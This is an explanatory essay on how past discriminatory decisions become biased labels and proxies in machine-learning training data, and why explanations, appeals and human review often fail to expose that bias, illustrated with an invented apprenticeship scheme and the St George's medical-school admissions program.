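# Historical discrimination in training data, and why the right to contest a decision does not remove it

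## How past decisions become training data, and what it means to contest a decision

Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use statistical models to help them make decisions about people. Most of these models are built with machine learning, in which a program derives the decision rule from a large set of past cases, called the training data. If the people who decided those cases treated one group worse than another, the model can reproduce the difference when it scores people today.

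Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several remedies for a person who receives a bad decision from such a model. The person can ask for an explanation, ask what to change before applying again, ask for a human to review the case, or contest the decision. These remedies start from a single decision, but discrimination in training data is in thousands of old cases about other people, and challenging one decision does not obviously remove it.

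### From a loan file to a new decision

*South German Credit* (2019), a dataset in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, contains 1,000 German loans from 1973 to 1975, one per row. Twenty columns hold features, the recorded facts about a person that a model uses as input. They include the length of the loan, the borrower's savings and age, time with the current employer, whether the borrower had a telephone landline in their name, and whether the borrower was a foreign worker. One more column holds the label, the recorded outcome or judgement that the model learns to predict. In this dataset, the label is "good" if the borrower complied with the contract and "bad" if not.

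A row like that is the result of several earlier decisions. The sample contains only loans that the bank granted, so a clerk had already approved each application, and an applicant whom the bank refused presumably has no row. Someone graded the quality of the borrower's job on an ordered scale. Someone also combined sex and marital status into one code, in which single men share a number with women who are not single. Anyone who works with the file inherits these choices. Many researchers have used an older version of the same data, which also has severe errors in its coding information.

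A program then fits a model to the rows. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The program searches for the weights that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels. For a new applicant, the bank enters the same twenty facts, gets a probability of repayment and lends if that probability is above a threshold.

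The bank wants to know whether this applicant would repay. That is the target, and the label is a proxy for it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish a property of the person that nobody can observe at the time, the features the decision-maker can measure, and the decision, which depends on an estimated probability and a threshold. They regard the choice of threshold as an ethical one because it determines how many mistaken refusals the bank will accept. For loans, the label matches the target fairly closely, at least among people who got a loan, but in other fields the two can differ widely.

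### Four ways in which discrimination enters the data

Much of the later writing on the subject draws on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article on American discrimination law. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, retells that article's account with examples. Four mechanisms from this literature matter most when the data are records of past decisions.

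Past decisions become training data most plainly when a past judgement serves as the label. If a school trains a program on its old admission files, and the selectors used to mark women down, the program will mark women down too. Collecting more files does not help. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with two invented engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She adds many more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes because the new data contains the same kind of ratings.

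Sometimes the organisation has no record of what it wants to predict, so it uses a convenient measure instead. An employer who wants good workers but trains a model on punctuality will disadvantage people who can only afford to live far from work, however well they do the job. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* sets out consensus recommendations, including that those who document a dataset should flag stand-in measures like this one as labels at high risk of bias, along with labels that depended on one person's discretion.

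Both mechanisms produce label bias, a difference between label and target that is larger for one group or puts that group at a disadvantage. By contrast, if a measure is just noisy, and in the same way for everybody, the errors tend to cancel out over many cases, and the model ends up close to what it would have learned from correct labels. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) therefore reserve the term for systematic error, and they think virtually every real use of risk scores involves some label bias.

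Outcomes can also be missing altogether. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the outcome exists only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting it as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted a model to help with very small loans. He could check the model when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers had made, because the repayments were on file, but not when it would have made a loan that they had refused. So if the officers had turned away reliable borrowers from some group for no good reason, the data would hold few of the repayments that could have proved them wrong.

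The remaining mechanism works through the features. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, without naming it. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode can tell a model most of what a column for race would have told it. (Many writers also call the label a "proxy" for the target, which is a separate use of the word.)

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

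Deleting the protected characteristic before training fails as a precaution because the other columns together often contain the same information several times over. This approach is usually called "fairness through unawareness", and *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a Stanford MSE 125 course text, describes it as the folk theory of fair machine learning.

To measure how much the other features in a dataset reveal about a protected characteristic, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, trained a second model to predict it from all of them. The model can combine features, so no single one has to reveal the characteristic. The researchers scored the model by how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In a standard dataset on personal income, the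 score was 0.93 for sex. In a version of the German loan data, it was 0.79 for whether a borrower was over 25.

They then deliberately switched some women's labels in the income data from "high income" to "low", trained a model on the data without a column for sex, and tested it on people whose labels were unaltered. The test compared the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified. The share for men was 8 percentage points higher before any labels were switched, 21 points higher when one in five of the women's "high income" labels were switched, and 55 points higher when all of them were. Even without a sex column, the model applied the false "low" labels mostly to women, because the other features indicated sex.

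The effect was smaller where proxies were weak. In an employment dataset whose features revealed little about ethnicity (a score of 0.68), switching every positive label in the disadvantaged group widened the gap only from 5 points to 9. The model could not distinguish the groups very well, so the false labels lowered results for both. This suggests deleting strong proxies too, and when Ceccon and colleagues removed them one at a time, the false labels widened the gap less. But proxies usually carry other useful information. Years with the same employer can indicate a steady income as well as a borrower's age, and a bank that deletes the column loses information about both.

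### Accurate records, and tests that share their faults

Historical bias is unequal treatment or conditions in the past that the data record, even when they record them accurately. Suppose every entry in the loan file is correct, but employers in the 1970s kept foreign workers in insecure jobs, and more of them fell behind on their loans as a result. A model would accurately learn that foreign workers default more often, and the bank would hold the effects of that exclusion against the next foreign worker who applied. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies, so search results with 5 percent women would have matched reality, but whether they should match it is a question of values.

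A lender may well reply that the risk is real and that the purpose of the decision is to predict it. Better measurement cannot settle that dispute. As Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, correcting for the past would require knowing how a person would have done without the discrimination. No file contains that information.

Developers usually test a model by setting aside some of their records, often about a tenth, training it on the rest, and comparing its predictions with the labels on the held-out records. This is a good check on whether the model has learned a general pattern or merely memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal wrong labels if the held-out records share the same fault as the training records.

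Suppose a developer tests two hiring models on held-out records of 500 men and 500 women, with 250 people in each group suitable for the job. Past interviewers rated everyone correctly except for 50 suitable women, whom they rated unsuitable. Measured against their ratings, a model that copies the interviewers exactly scores 1,000 out of 1,000, while a model that classifies everyone correctly scores 950. The developer therefore rejects the correct model because of its lower score.

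Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation, where they knew who had actually committed offences. Police in the simulation arrested people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. A model given the neighbourhood always predicted arrests better than a model without it, but it predicted offences worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. If two people have equally long arrest records and only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, yet the model, trained on arrests, gives that person the higher risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved a more general result for models that are linear in the extra feature. Leaving that feature out improves prediction of the target (here, offences) if, among people alike in all the other features, it rises with the label (here, arrests) but falls with the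 target, or the other way round.

Outside a simulation, the data usually don't include the target, so nobody can run this comparison. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that one cannot tell from observational data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Finding out may take a study designed for the purpose, or a second outcome to compare with the label.

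### What a person can ask for

An explanation is information about why a model reached a decision. For laypeople, researchers most often propose counterfactual explanations, which state what change in a person's features would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Counterfactual explanations are appealing largely because a program can generate them easily, without anyone inspecting the model's internals, and because most people understand them immediately.

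Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have led to an interview. Recourse is meant to let people plan their lives around rules they did not make, so the advice has to name something they can act on, not something fixed such as their age.

In human review, a person checks the model's decision, either before it takes effect or after a complaint. The reviewer is supposed to consider circumstances that the model's features leave out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, requires safeguards for automated decisions, including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that reviewers often lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp the computer's recommendation.

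Contestability in the narrow sense is a person's ability to challenge a past decision and have it reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote define it by the information a person needs to do this, and they require fairly little evidence, only enough to show a serious possibility of error and start a review. Recourse helps a person change on the assumption that the decision was right, whereas someone who contests a decision, as Freiesleben and colleagues put it, presumes that it may be wrong. The two therefore require different information. For example, a borrower who learns that paying off another loan would have been enough for approval has recourse. If the borrower instead learns that the bank would have accepted the same application from someone who was not a foreign worker, the borrower has grounds to contest the decision but can't use the information as advice.

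In the broad sense, contestability means that people can challenge a system at every stage, including the choice of data. Huang and Grote are aware of this usage but prefer a narrower one, because what a person needs to know about one decision may differ greatly from what it takes to defend a model for a whole population. They call the defence of the model "justification", and it includes showing that the label fits the target, which they leave to developers and institutions. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that an applicant who contests a decision in the narrow sense disputes only one row of data and leaves to others the question of whether the labels in all the other rows were fair.

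## What explanations and appeals can show when the labels are biased

Anyone who contests a decision needs a standard for what the right decision would have been. Freiesleben and colleagues take that standard from the decision-maker's own aims, such as a bank's aim to lend to people who will repay or a school's aim to punish students who cheated. They call a decision "normatively correct" if it fits the fact the decision-maker cares about, so a loan is normatively correct if the borrower would repay it. "Normative" refers here only to norms the decision-maker has adopted, which may be bad.

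Nobody can know in advance who will repay, so a weaker standard, epistemic correctness, relies on probabilities. Let x stand for a person's features, p(x) for the true probability that someone with those features has the property in question, and τ for the cut-off. The epistemically correct decision is "yes" if p(x) is above τ and "no" otherwise. A model only estimates p(x), so its decisions can differ from the epistemically correct ones. An epistemically correct decision can also turn out badly, for instance when a borrower with excellent prospects loses their job.

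These two standards define the upper two of four levels of contestability. A decision is normatively contestable if it is wrong about the person, and epistemically contestable if it is wrong about what the person's features warrant. The third level, "somewhere contestability", means that the model gets the decision wrong for someone with similar features, who may or may not be the person complaining. The lowest level, "somewhere inaccuracy", means that the estimated probability is off for someone similar, though the decision may still be right. Only the upper two levels are reasons to reverse a decision, since most models make errors somewhere.

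Huang and Grote ask for less evidence, only enough to start a review. They assume the person contesting the decision is a layperson, perhaps with expert help, and that the organisation may prefer its errors to stay hidden.

Both accounts depend on a way to tell correct decisions from incorrect ones, and biased labels interfere with that. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that epistemic correctness becomes a problematic standard when the data reflect discrimination, and they leave the problem to the literature on fairness. The following example therefore goes beyond their paper by applying their theorems to biased labels.

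### An example with biased labels

Suppose a city uses a model to fill places in an apprenticeship scheme. Its two neighbourhoods, North and South, each house one ethnic group. Applicants take a test, and in both neighbourhoods 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are qualified. Officials used to choose the apprentices, and they accepted 90% of qualified applicants from North but only 60% of those from South, along with 10% of unqualified applicants from each. The model learns from their decisions and has two features, the test score and the neighbourhood.

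Of 100 high scorers from North, 80 were qualified. The officials accepted 72 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20, for a total of 74. From South, they accepted 48 qualified high scorers and 2 others, for a total of 50. The rates for low scorers are calculated the same way.

| Applicants | Qualified (both neighbourhoods) | Accepted in the past, North | Accepted in the past, South |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 80% | 74% | 50% |
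| Low score | 20% | 26% | 20% |

With enough records, the model's estimates will be close to the past acceptance rates. The city offers a place to anyone whose estimate is above 0.6, so only high scorers from North get in.

Lena, a high scorer from South, has a 0.8 chance of being qualified, well above the cut-off. If p(x) is the probability of being qualified, her refusal is epistemically incorrect and she ought to be able to contest it. But the city's files record whom the officials accepted, not who was qualified. If p(x) is the probability of acceptance, Lena's is 0.50 and her refusal is correct. A developer who tests the model on held-out records will find that its estimates are right for both South and North.

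### Correcting the file

The simplest ground for an appeal is a mistake in the person's record. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its system has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual explanation might reveal the mistake if it happened to mention that ratio, but they think it is easier and more reliable for the bank to show her the file and ask whether it is right. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people query the model with corrected values. According to their Theorem 5, the original decision is epistemically contestable if the model's decisions are epistemically correct and the person proves that the true features would have produced a different decision.

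Lena's file contains no mistake, so she has nothing to correct. Other applicants may have mistakes to correct, but whether a correction gets them a place can depend on their neighbourhood. Suppose a clerk has entered a low score for an applicant who scored high. In North, correcting it raises the estimate from 0.26 to 0.74, and the applicant gets a place. In South, the same correction raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.50, and the applicant still doesn't get one.

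The theorem assumes that the model is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a decision-maker who denied it would have to question the model they rely on. But someone does have to question the model when the labels are biased. Suppose the file wrongly places a high scorer from South in North, and the city accepts her. Correcting her address lowers her estimate to 0.50, so by the theorem's reasoning it was a mistake to accept her. Yet her chance of being qualified was 0.8 all along, so the city was right to accept her, given its own aim.

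### Counterfactual explanations

Lena can ask what would have changed the decision, and the only answer is that she would have got a place if she had lived in North. This counterfactual is useful to her. Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual gives someone grounds to contest a decision when it changes a feature that the decision-maker is not allowed to use. So a counterfactual can expose direct use of race, and it can also expose the use of neighbourhood if the rules treat neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnicity.

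If the rules forbid the city to use neighbourhoods, Lena may win. If they permit it, the reviewer can check the records and correctly reply that high scorers from South had a lower acceptance rate. The counterfactual does not show that officials caused that lower rate by turning away qualified people.

Freiesleben and colleagues show more formally why a counterfactual is weak evidence about the decision it explains. It is evidence of error only when combined with a rule of thumb, here that very similar people should receive the same decision. If the rule applies and two similar people receive different decisions, one decision must be wrong, but it could be either. In their example, the true probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 with a single feature, and the cut-off is 0.5. Their model rejects an applicant at 0.2 and accepts one just above 0.25. Both should be rejected, so the counterfactual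 reveals a real error, but the error is in the other applicant's favour. Similarly, in Lena's case, the city could make its decisions consistent by accepting high scorers from South or by rejecting those from North, and only someone who knew that 80% of each group was qualified could tell which was right.

Two other popular kinds of explanation have the same limitation. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple linear one for cases close to a particular person's, to show which features push the estimate up or down. Anchors are rules that almost guarantee a particular decision for similar people. Freiesleben and colleagues tried such methods on the German loan data. One of their models, a deep decision tree, rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also showed that a larger loan improved the applicant's chances. This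 pattern is strange, and the tree was a poor model, classifying 68% of test cases correctly when approving everyone would have been right for 70%. But the strange pattern did not settle whether this applicant deserved the loan.

Many counterfactuals are also true at once. Huang and Grote call this the "Rashomon problem", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. They discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. It might be true both that a better test result would have got Behm hired and that more work experience would have. If an organisation decides which counterfactual to disclose, it can pick the harmless one.

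Sometimes a counterfactual is revealing only if it changes several features at once. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model would still not have selected an applicant for interview if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have selected a white man. The apprenticeship model produces the same pattern for a low scorer from South. Moving to North would raise the estimate only to 0.26, and a high score would raise it only to 0.50, but both changes together would raise it to 0.74. There are three combinations to test with two suspect features and 31 with five.

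Lena can at least ask about the neighbourhood column. If the city deleted it and the model inferred the same information from her school, her bus route and her family's length of residence, changing any one of these might not reverse the decision. Each feature would also look harmless. Researchers have tested whether people recognise proxies in loan decisions.

Some critics object that many of these methods treat protected characteristics such as race and sex as separate ingredients that can vary while everything else stays fixed. A person's sex affects their likely income, career and marital history, so someone who is "the same except for sex" may hardly exist. These critics propose a genealogical approach, tracing the conditions that produced a biased result instead of looking for one responsible feature. They would treat Lena's counterfactual as a lead and then examine how the officials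 chose apprentices in South. They would also direct recommendations at the developers, since advising someone to change jobs or move house does nothing about the discrimination that led to the refusal. This is sensible advice, but an investigator needs access to far more than Lena's decision to follow it.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues think a better ground for contesting a decision is disagreement among models, when the developer had no reason to choose one over another. Building a model involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that perform about equally well but treat some individuals differently. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, though Huang and Grote use the name for something else.

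Suppose 30 of 100 such models would accept an applicant and 70 would refuse. If acceptance is correct, 70 are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30 are wrong. Theorem 4 makes this general. If the features contain no errors, the probability that a randomly chosen model decides incorrectly is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares:

P(incorrect decision) ≥ min{P(accept), P(refuse)}.

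The proof does not depend on where the labels came from, so the bound still holds when they are biased. In Lena's case, though, every model refuses her. One that learns the rates in the table estimates 0.50 for her, and a logistic regression with a single weight for each feature, fitted to equal numbers of people in all four groups, estimates about 0.53. Changing the random numbers has little effect when there are many records. The smaller share is therefore zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the probability of error is at least zero, while the actual probability, measured against her chance of being qualified, is 1.

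The one exception is a model that ignores neighbourhood. It would pool all high scorers, estimate 0.62 for each and let Lena in. With equal numbers in the four groups, it would also match the officials' past decisions as often as the other model, 69.5% of the time. A developer who included it among the equally good models would find the disagreement Lena needs. But if twice as many high scorers had come from South as from North, the pooled estimate would be 0.58 and nobody would get in. And a developer who compared the estimated probabilities, instead of just counting matches, would prefer the model that uses neighbourhood.

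Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how much the models disagree about them. That is valuable for someone near the cut-off, but Lena would probably learn that all the models agreed, which would sound like confirmation that the city was right.

*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) varies the labels as well. In its example, a company sets salaries with a model trained on its current employees' pay, and suspects that it has underpaid women. The model predicts a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If each woman in the training data might have deserved up to $10,000 more, models trained on the many possible corrected datasets predict salaries from $68,000 to $83,000 for the same employee. A prediction is robust if it stays within a chosen distance of the original whichever of these datasets is used.

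For linear regression, they can calculate the range exactly without training all the models. A linear regression's prediction for one person is a weighted sum of all the labels in the training data, and the weights depend only on the features. They can therefore work out how far each permitted change to a label would move the prediction, and make the most influential changes first. They report that in real datasets, the predictions for many people are not robust to reasonable assumptions about errors.

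This approach works much better for Lena. The officials accepted 50 of every 100 high scorers from South. If 11 of the refusals should have been acceptances, the rate rises to 0.61 and Lena gets a place. The officials wrongly refused 32 qualified people, so correcting about a third of those mistakes reverses the decision.

However, someone has to decide which labels might be wrong, and in which direction. Meyer and colleagues point out that the same pay gap could be described as men being overpaid, which produces different corrected datasets and can change the conclusions. The city could likewise claim that its officials had been too generous to North. The calculation shows how much depends on the suspect labels but cannot establish that they are wrong.

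*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a method of searching for wrong labels. It measures how strongly each training case influences the model's mistakes on test cases, and flags the cases with the greatest average influence. But the method counts a prediction as a mistake when it disagrees with the test label, and in the city's files the same officials supplied both the training and test labels.

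### New evidence about the person

A person can also offer facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might show drafts or handwritten notes. Huang and Grote give the hypothetical example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. His complaint can be valid even if the model is accurate for nearly everyone else.

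In Theorem 6, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that using additional features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided that the probabilities are correct both with and without them. This holds in general for the number of errors only if the cut-off is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 implies that a wrong acceptance is one and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal, and additional features then never increase the expected total of errors weighted in that way. In both cases, a decision-maker should be willing to look at more evidence.

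Suppose Lena passes a work trial that 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people pass. A reviewer who treats the model's 0.50 as Lena's chance of being qualified before the trial should raise it to 0.90, and she gets her place. This ground for appeal is the most likely to help her because it adds information about the target that does not depend on the officials' judgments.

Who weighs the evidence matters a great deal, because a human reviewer can consider whether Lena is qualified. If the city instead adds the trial to its records as another feature and retrains the model on the old labels, the model can only estimate whether the officials would have accepted her, and she may be no better off. The officials accepted only 60% of qualified applicants from South, so even a perfect test of qualification would give such an applicant an estimate of only 0.60, which is not above the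 cut-off.

A successful appeal also changes little for anyone else. High scorers from North need no work trial, while other high scorers from South are still refused unless they appeal too. The labels that produced the refusals remain in the file. The city could add the outcomes of appeals to its training data, but this would take a long time to have an effect. If the file contains 1,000 high scorers from South, of whom the officials accepted 500, the acceptance rate passes 0.6 only after more than 250 successful appeals, even if the city adds no new refusals.

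### Repeated queries, case workers and debate about the data

Huang and Grote recognise that a single counterfactual is not enough, so they propose letting people put several queries of their own to the model. The organisation then cannot choose the explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), which surveys 168 legal cases, proposes a similar right to test a decision with changed inputs before any lawsuit begins. The number of queries would need a limit, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

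Queries would let Lena rule out innocent explanations and compare her treatment with that of people in North. In this small example, she could try every possible input. If the city disclosed the probabilities, she would have all four acceptance rates in the table, which fully describe the model, and good reason to suspect discrimination. But she still wouldn't have the column showing how many people were qualified, so she couldn't rebut a claim by the city that the groups really differed.

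For people who do not know what to ask, Huang and Grote suggest case workers with legal, statistical and practical knowledge. A case worker could have advised Behm to ask about the personality test. One might help Lena even more, because someone who has handled dozens of refusals from South may know that several of those applicants later did well in similar jobs. That would be evidence about the target, but it would come from the case worker's experience of other people and not from any explanation of Lena's decision.

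Designers who favour contestability in the broader sense look for five features in the finished system: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. They combine these with six practices: precautions before development starts, open debate about design choices, quality checks during development, monitoring after deployment, measures to reduce risk such as user training, and third-party oversight.

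Several of these safeguards would not help Lena if everyone involved trusted the labels. One proposal is to have a second automated system, run from outside the organisation, and send a case to a human when the two systems disagree. If the second system had been trained on the same officials' decisions, it would refuse her too. Open debate about design choices is more promising because it includes the choice of training data and takes place before the model exists. Residents of South could object to using the officials' decisions as labels. They could ask the city to assess a sample of the people it had turned away, or to train the model only on records from North. A model trained only on those records would give every high scorer an estimate of 0.74, and Lena would get in.

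Ceccon and colleagues found in their experiments that even fairly weak label bias could make it better to leave out a disadvantaged group's records than to include them with false labels. Leaving them out works for the city because a test score means the same thing in both neighbourhoods. Where it doesn't, a model trained on one group may work badly for the other.

The broad proposals therefore cover the labels in principle, but it is less clear that an organisation following them would examine the labels in practice. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) want people to be able to challenge intermediate data and causal assumptions as well as final decisions. They also acknowledge that individual complaints may not deal with systemic harm unless someone aggregates them. They propose measuring a system's contestability with a score from 0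 to 1, based on eight weighted properties. Explainability counts for 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and built-in safeguards count for 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing for 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and the quality of explanations for 0.07 each.

The auditing item covers the data, the model and its safeguards, but its points depend on whether the auditors are internal or independent. None of the eight items covers whether the labels measure what the decision-maker wants to know. A system could score 0.90 with no audit. Moreira and colleagues give a bank's credit model 0.44 in their worked example, although the entries in their table add up to 0.51. Most of the improvements they recommend concern clearer explanations, easier and faster appeals, and better access to information. The city could adopt all of these and still refuse qualified people from South.

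### Who has to show that the labels are sound

Huang and Grote would not regard Lena's difficulty as an objection to their account, because they think justifying a model includes showing that its label is valid. A person who contests a decision has to find the error, but the model's developers and the organisations that use it must show that it is reliable and fair. Huang and Grote compare this with public trust in science, where laypeople cannot check most results themselves but are entitled to assurance that competent people have done so.

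This is a reasonable reply, and it would be unfair to expect Lena to prove what happened to thousands of earlier applicants. Stewart similarly sees individual rights to evidence as a complement to structural remedies, not a replacement for them. But the usual way to show that a model is reliable is to test it on held-out records, and the city's model would pass. Huang and Grote therefore also call for construct validation, which means checking that a measurable quantity represents what it is meant to represent. The city would have to find out how many of the people its officials turned away could have done the job.

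## Admissions and hiring: models that learn from past selections

A London medical school once did much the same thing as Lena's invented city. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to take over the first round of selection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, about 2,500 people applied each year, and the assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone. About 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer, so the first round decided the outcome for most applicants.

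*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how Franglen built the program. He hoped to save work and have applicants treated more consistently. He analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's results had a 90 to 95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Franglen did by hand what a machine-learning program does when it searches for weights, and in both cases past selections serve as the labels. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

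The national application form had no question about race, so the school deduced it from the surname and place of birth. The program then gave women and people from ethnic minorities worse scores than their academic records warranted. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They also point out that the program reproduced the selectors' existing bias and introduced no new bias.

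The school's administrators took the program's close match with the panel as proof that it could replace the panel. But a program without the penalties would probably have matched less well, since the panel applied them too. The test was also too coarse to reveal the penalties. If the figure means agreement in 90 to 95% of cases, as IEEE Spectrum reads it, the program and the panel disagreed about 5 to 10% of applicants, which is more than the 3% (60 people) who lost an interview.

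### How the bias came to light

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, tells the story in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned internally that the program discriminated. His line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", because Collier had worked on discrimination for years. Collier knew nothing about the program, but he had noticed a handwritten number on the application forms of the people he interviewed. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students. The only reply did not address his question, and the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program.

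In November 1986 Collier passed an open door while Evans was entering applications. He saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, it was 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the first version would get an interview and the second would not. According to IEEE Spectrum, the official inquiry later found that a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points and that being a woman lowered it by 3 on average. These add up to the 18-point difference Collier saw, though on IEEE Spectrum's scale higher scores are better. Franglen came into the room during the test, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied that it used to be worse.

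The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that handled such complaints. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The commission could have served the school with a formal notice but decided against it. The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. If the estimate of 60 a year held for all four years the program was in use, up to 240 people lost an interview.

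Accounts differ on what the school knew. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that an internal review found rules about names and places of birth, and that Franglen assured the committee they came from data on previous admissions and had only a marginal effect. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports the school's position that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point at the reviews. If IEEE Spectrum is right, Franglen defended the rules by citing their source in past decisions, when that source was the problem with them.

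The make-up of the student body also made St George's look fairer than it was. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many of them had got in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places after the exam results. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37% came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. A useful comparison of the two schools needed the ethnic origin of all applicants, which the national admissions body only began to collect in 1990, after the commission had recommended it.

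In the seminar papers *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks, 1993), John Wrench calls St George's a rare case in which anyone could prove such discrimination. Statistics can show that a group is under-represented, but not whether selectors' prejudice is part of the reason. At St George's, the prejudice had become a rule in a program, which an investigator could read.

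Scrapping a program does not change the selectors it imitated, and the problem was not limited to St George's. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 applicants to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests selectors were reacting to the name itself.

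### What an appeal at St George's could have shown

Suppose the applicant with a score of 37 had appealed. Checking her file would not have helped, because everything on the form was true and the form did not mention race. A human review would have sent her application back to the assessors whose choices the program had copied. If she had asked what would have got her an interview, the school could have answered, perhaps truthfully, that better grades would have.

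Yet Collier's test was a counterfactual explanation, and it exposed the discrimination in a few minutes. It worked because the program had separate entries for race and sex and Collier could choose what to change. Huang and Grote's proposal to let people put their own queries to a model would have given applicants the same opportunity. In the 1980s no applicant had it, and Collier, a senior member of staff, got it only by chance.

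Even so, the test could only show how the program used race and sex, and other information linked to them could have carried the selectors' preferences even if neither was entered. Paul Taylor, in the same seminar papers as Wrench, gives an example from 1990 university applications. Only 4.7% of white applicants had taken more than two resits of their A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, compared with over 15% of Black, Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi applicants. Many institutions valued resit grades less. A rule against resits would have looked like an academic standard, and an applicant who discovered it would have had trouble showing that it was too harsh.

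### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon abandoned an internal hiring algorithm that penalised résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation, as at St George's, is that the algorithm learned from past hiring that had favoured men. An investigator can change a form field to test its effect, but in a résumé the information about sex is scattered through the text, so a rejected applicant who wondered whether it mattered would have to guess which words to change.

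Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, suggest another possible explanation. Even with fair labels, a model can treat men and women differently if its inputs omit something that matters for the job and is more common in one sex. The model then uses signs of sex as a substitute for the missing information. From the outside, the result looks the same as the effect of biased labels, but correcting the labels would not fix it. Without Amazon's data, nobody can tell which explanation is right, so this famous case is weaker evidence about past discrimination than it appears.

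### Screening with language models

Employers can now automate screening without records of their past hiring decisions by using a large language model, which learns from an enormous collection of general text, to score résumés. Any bias in the scores then comes from that text or from later training, in which developers reward some answers over others, so there is no file of past selections to inspect.

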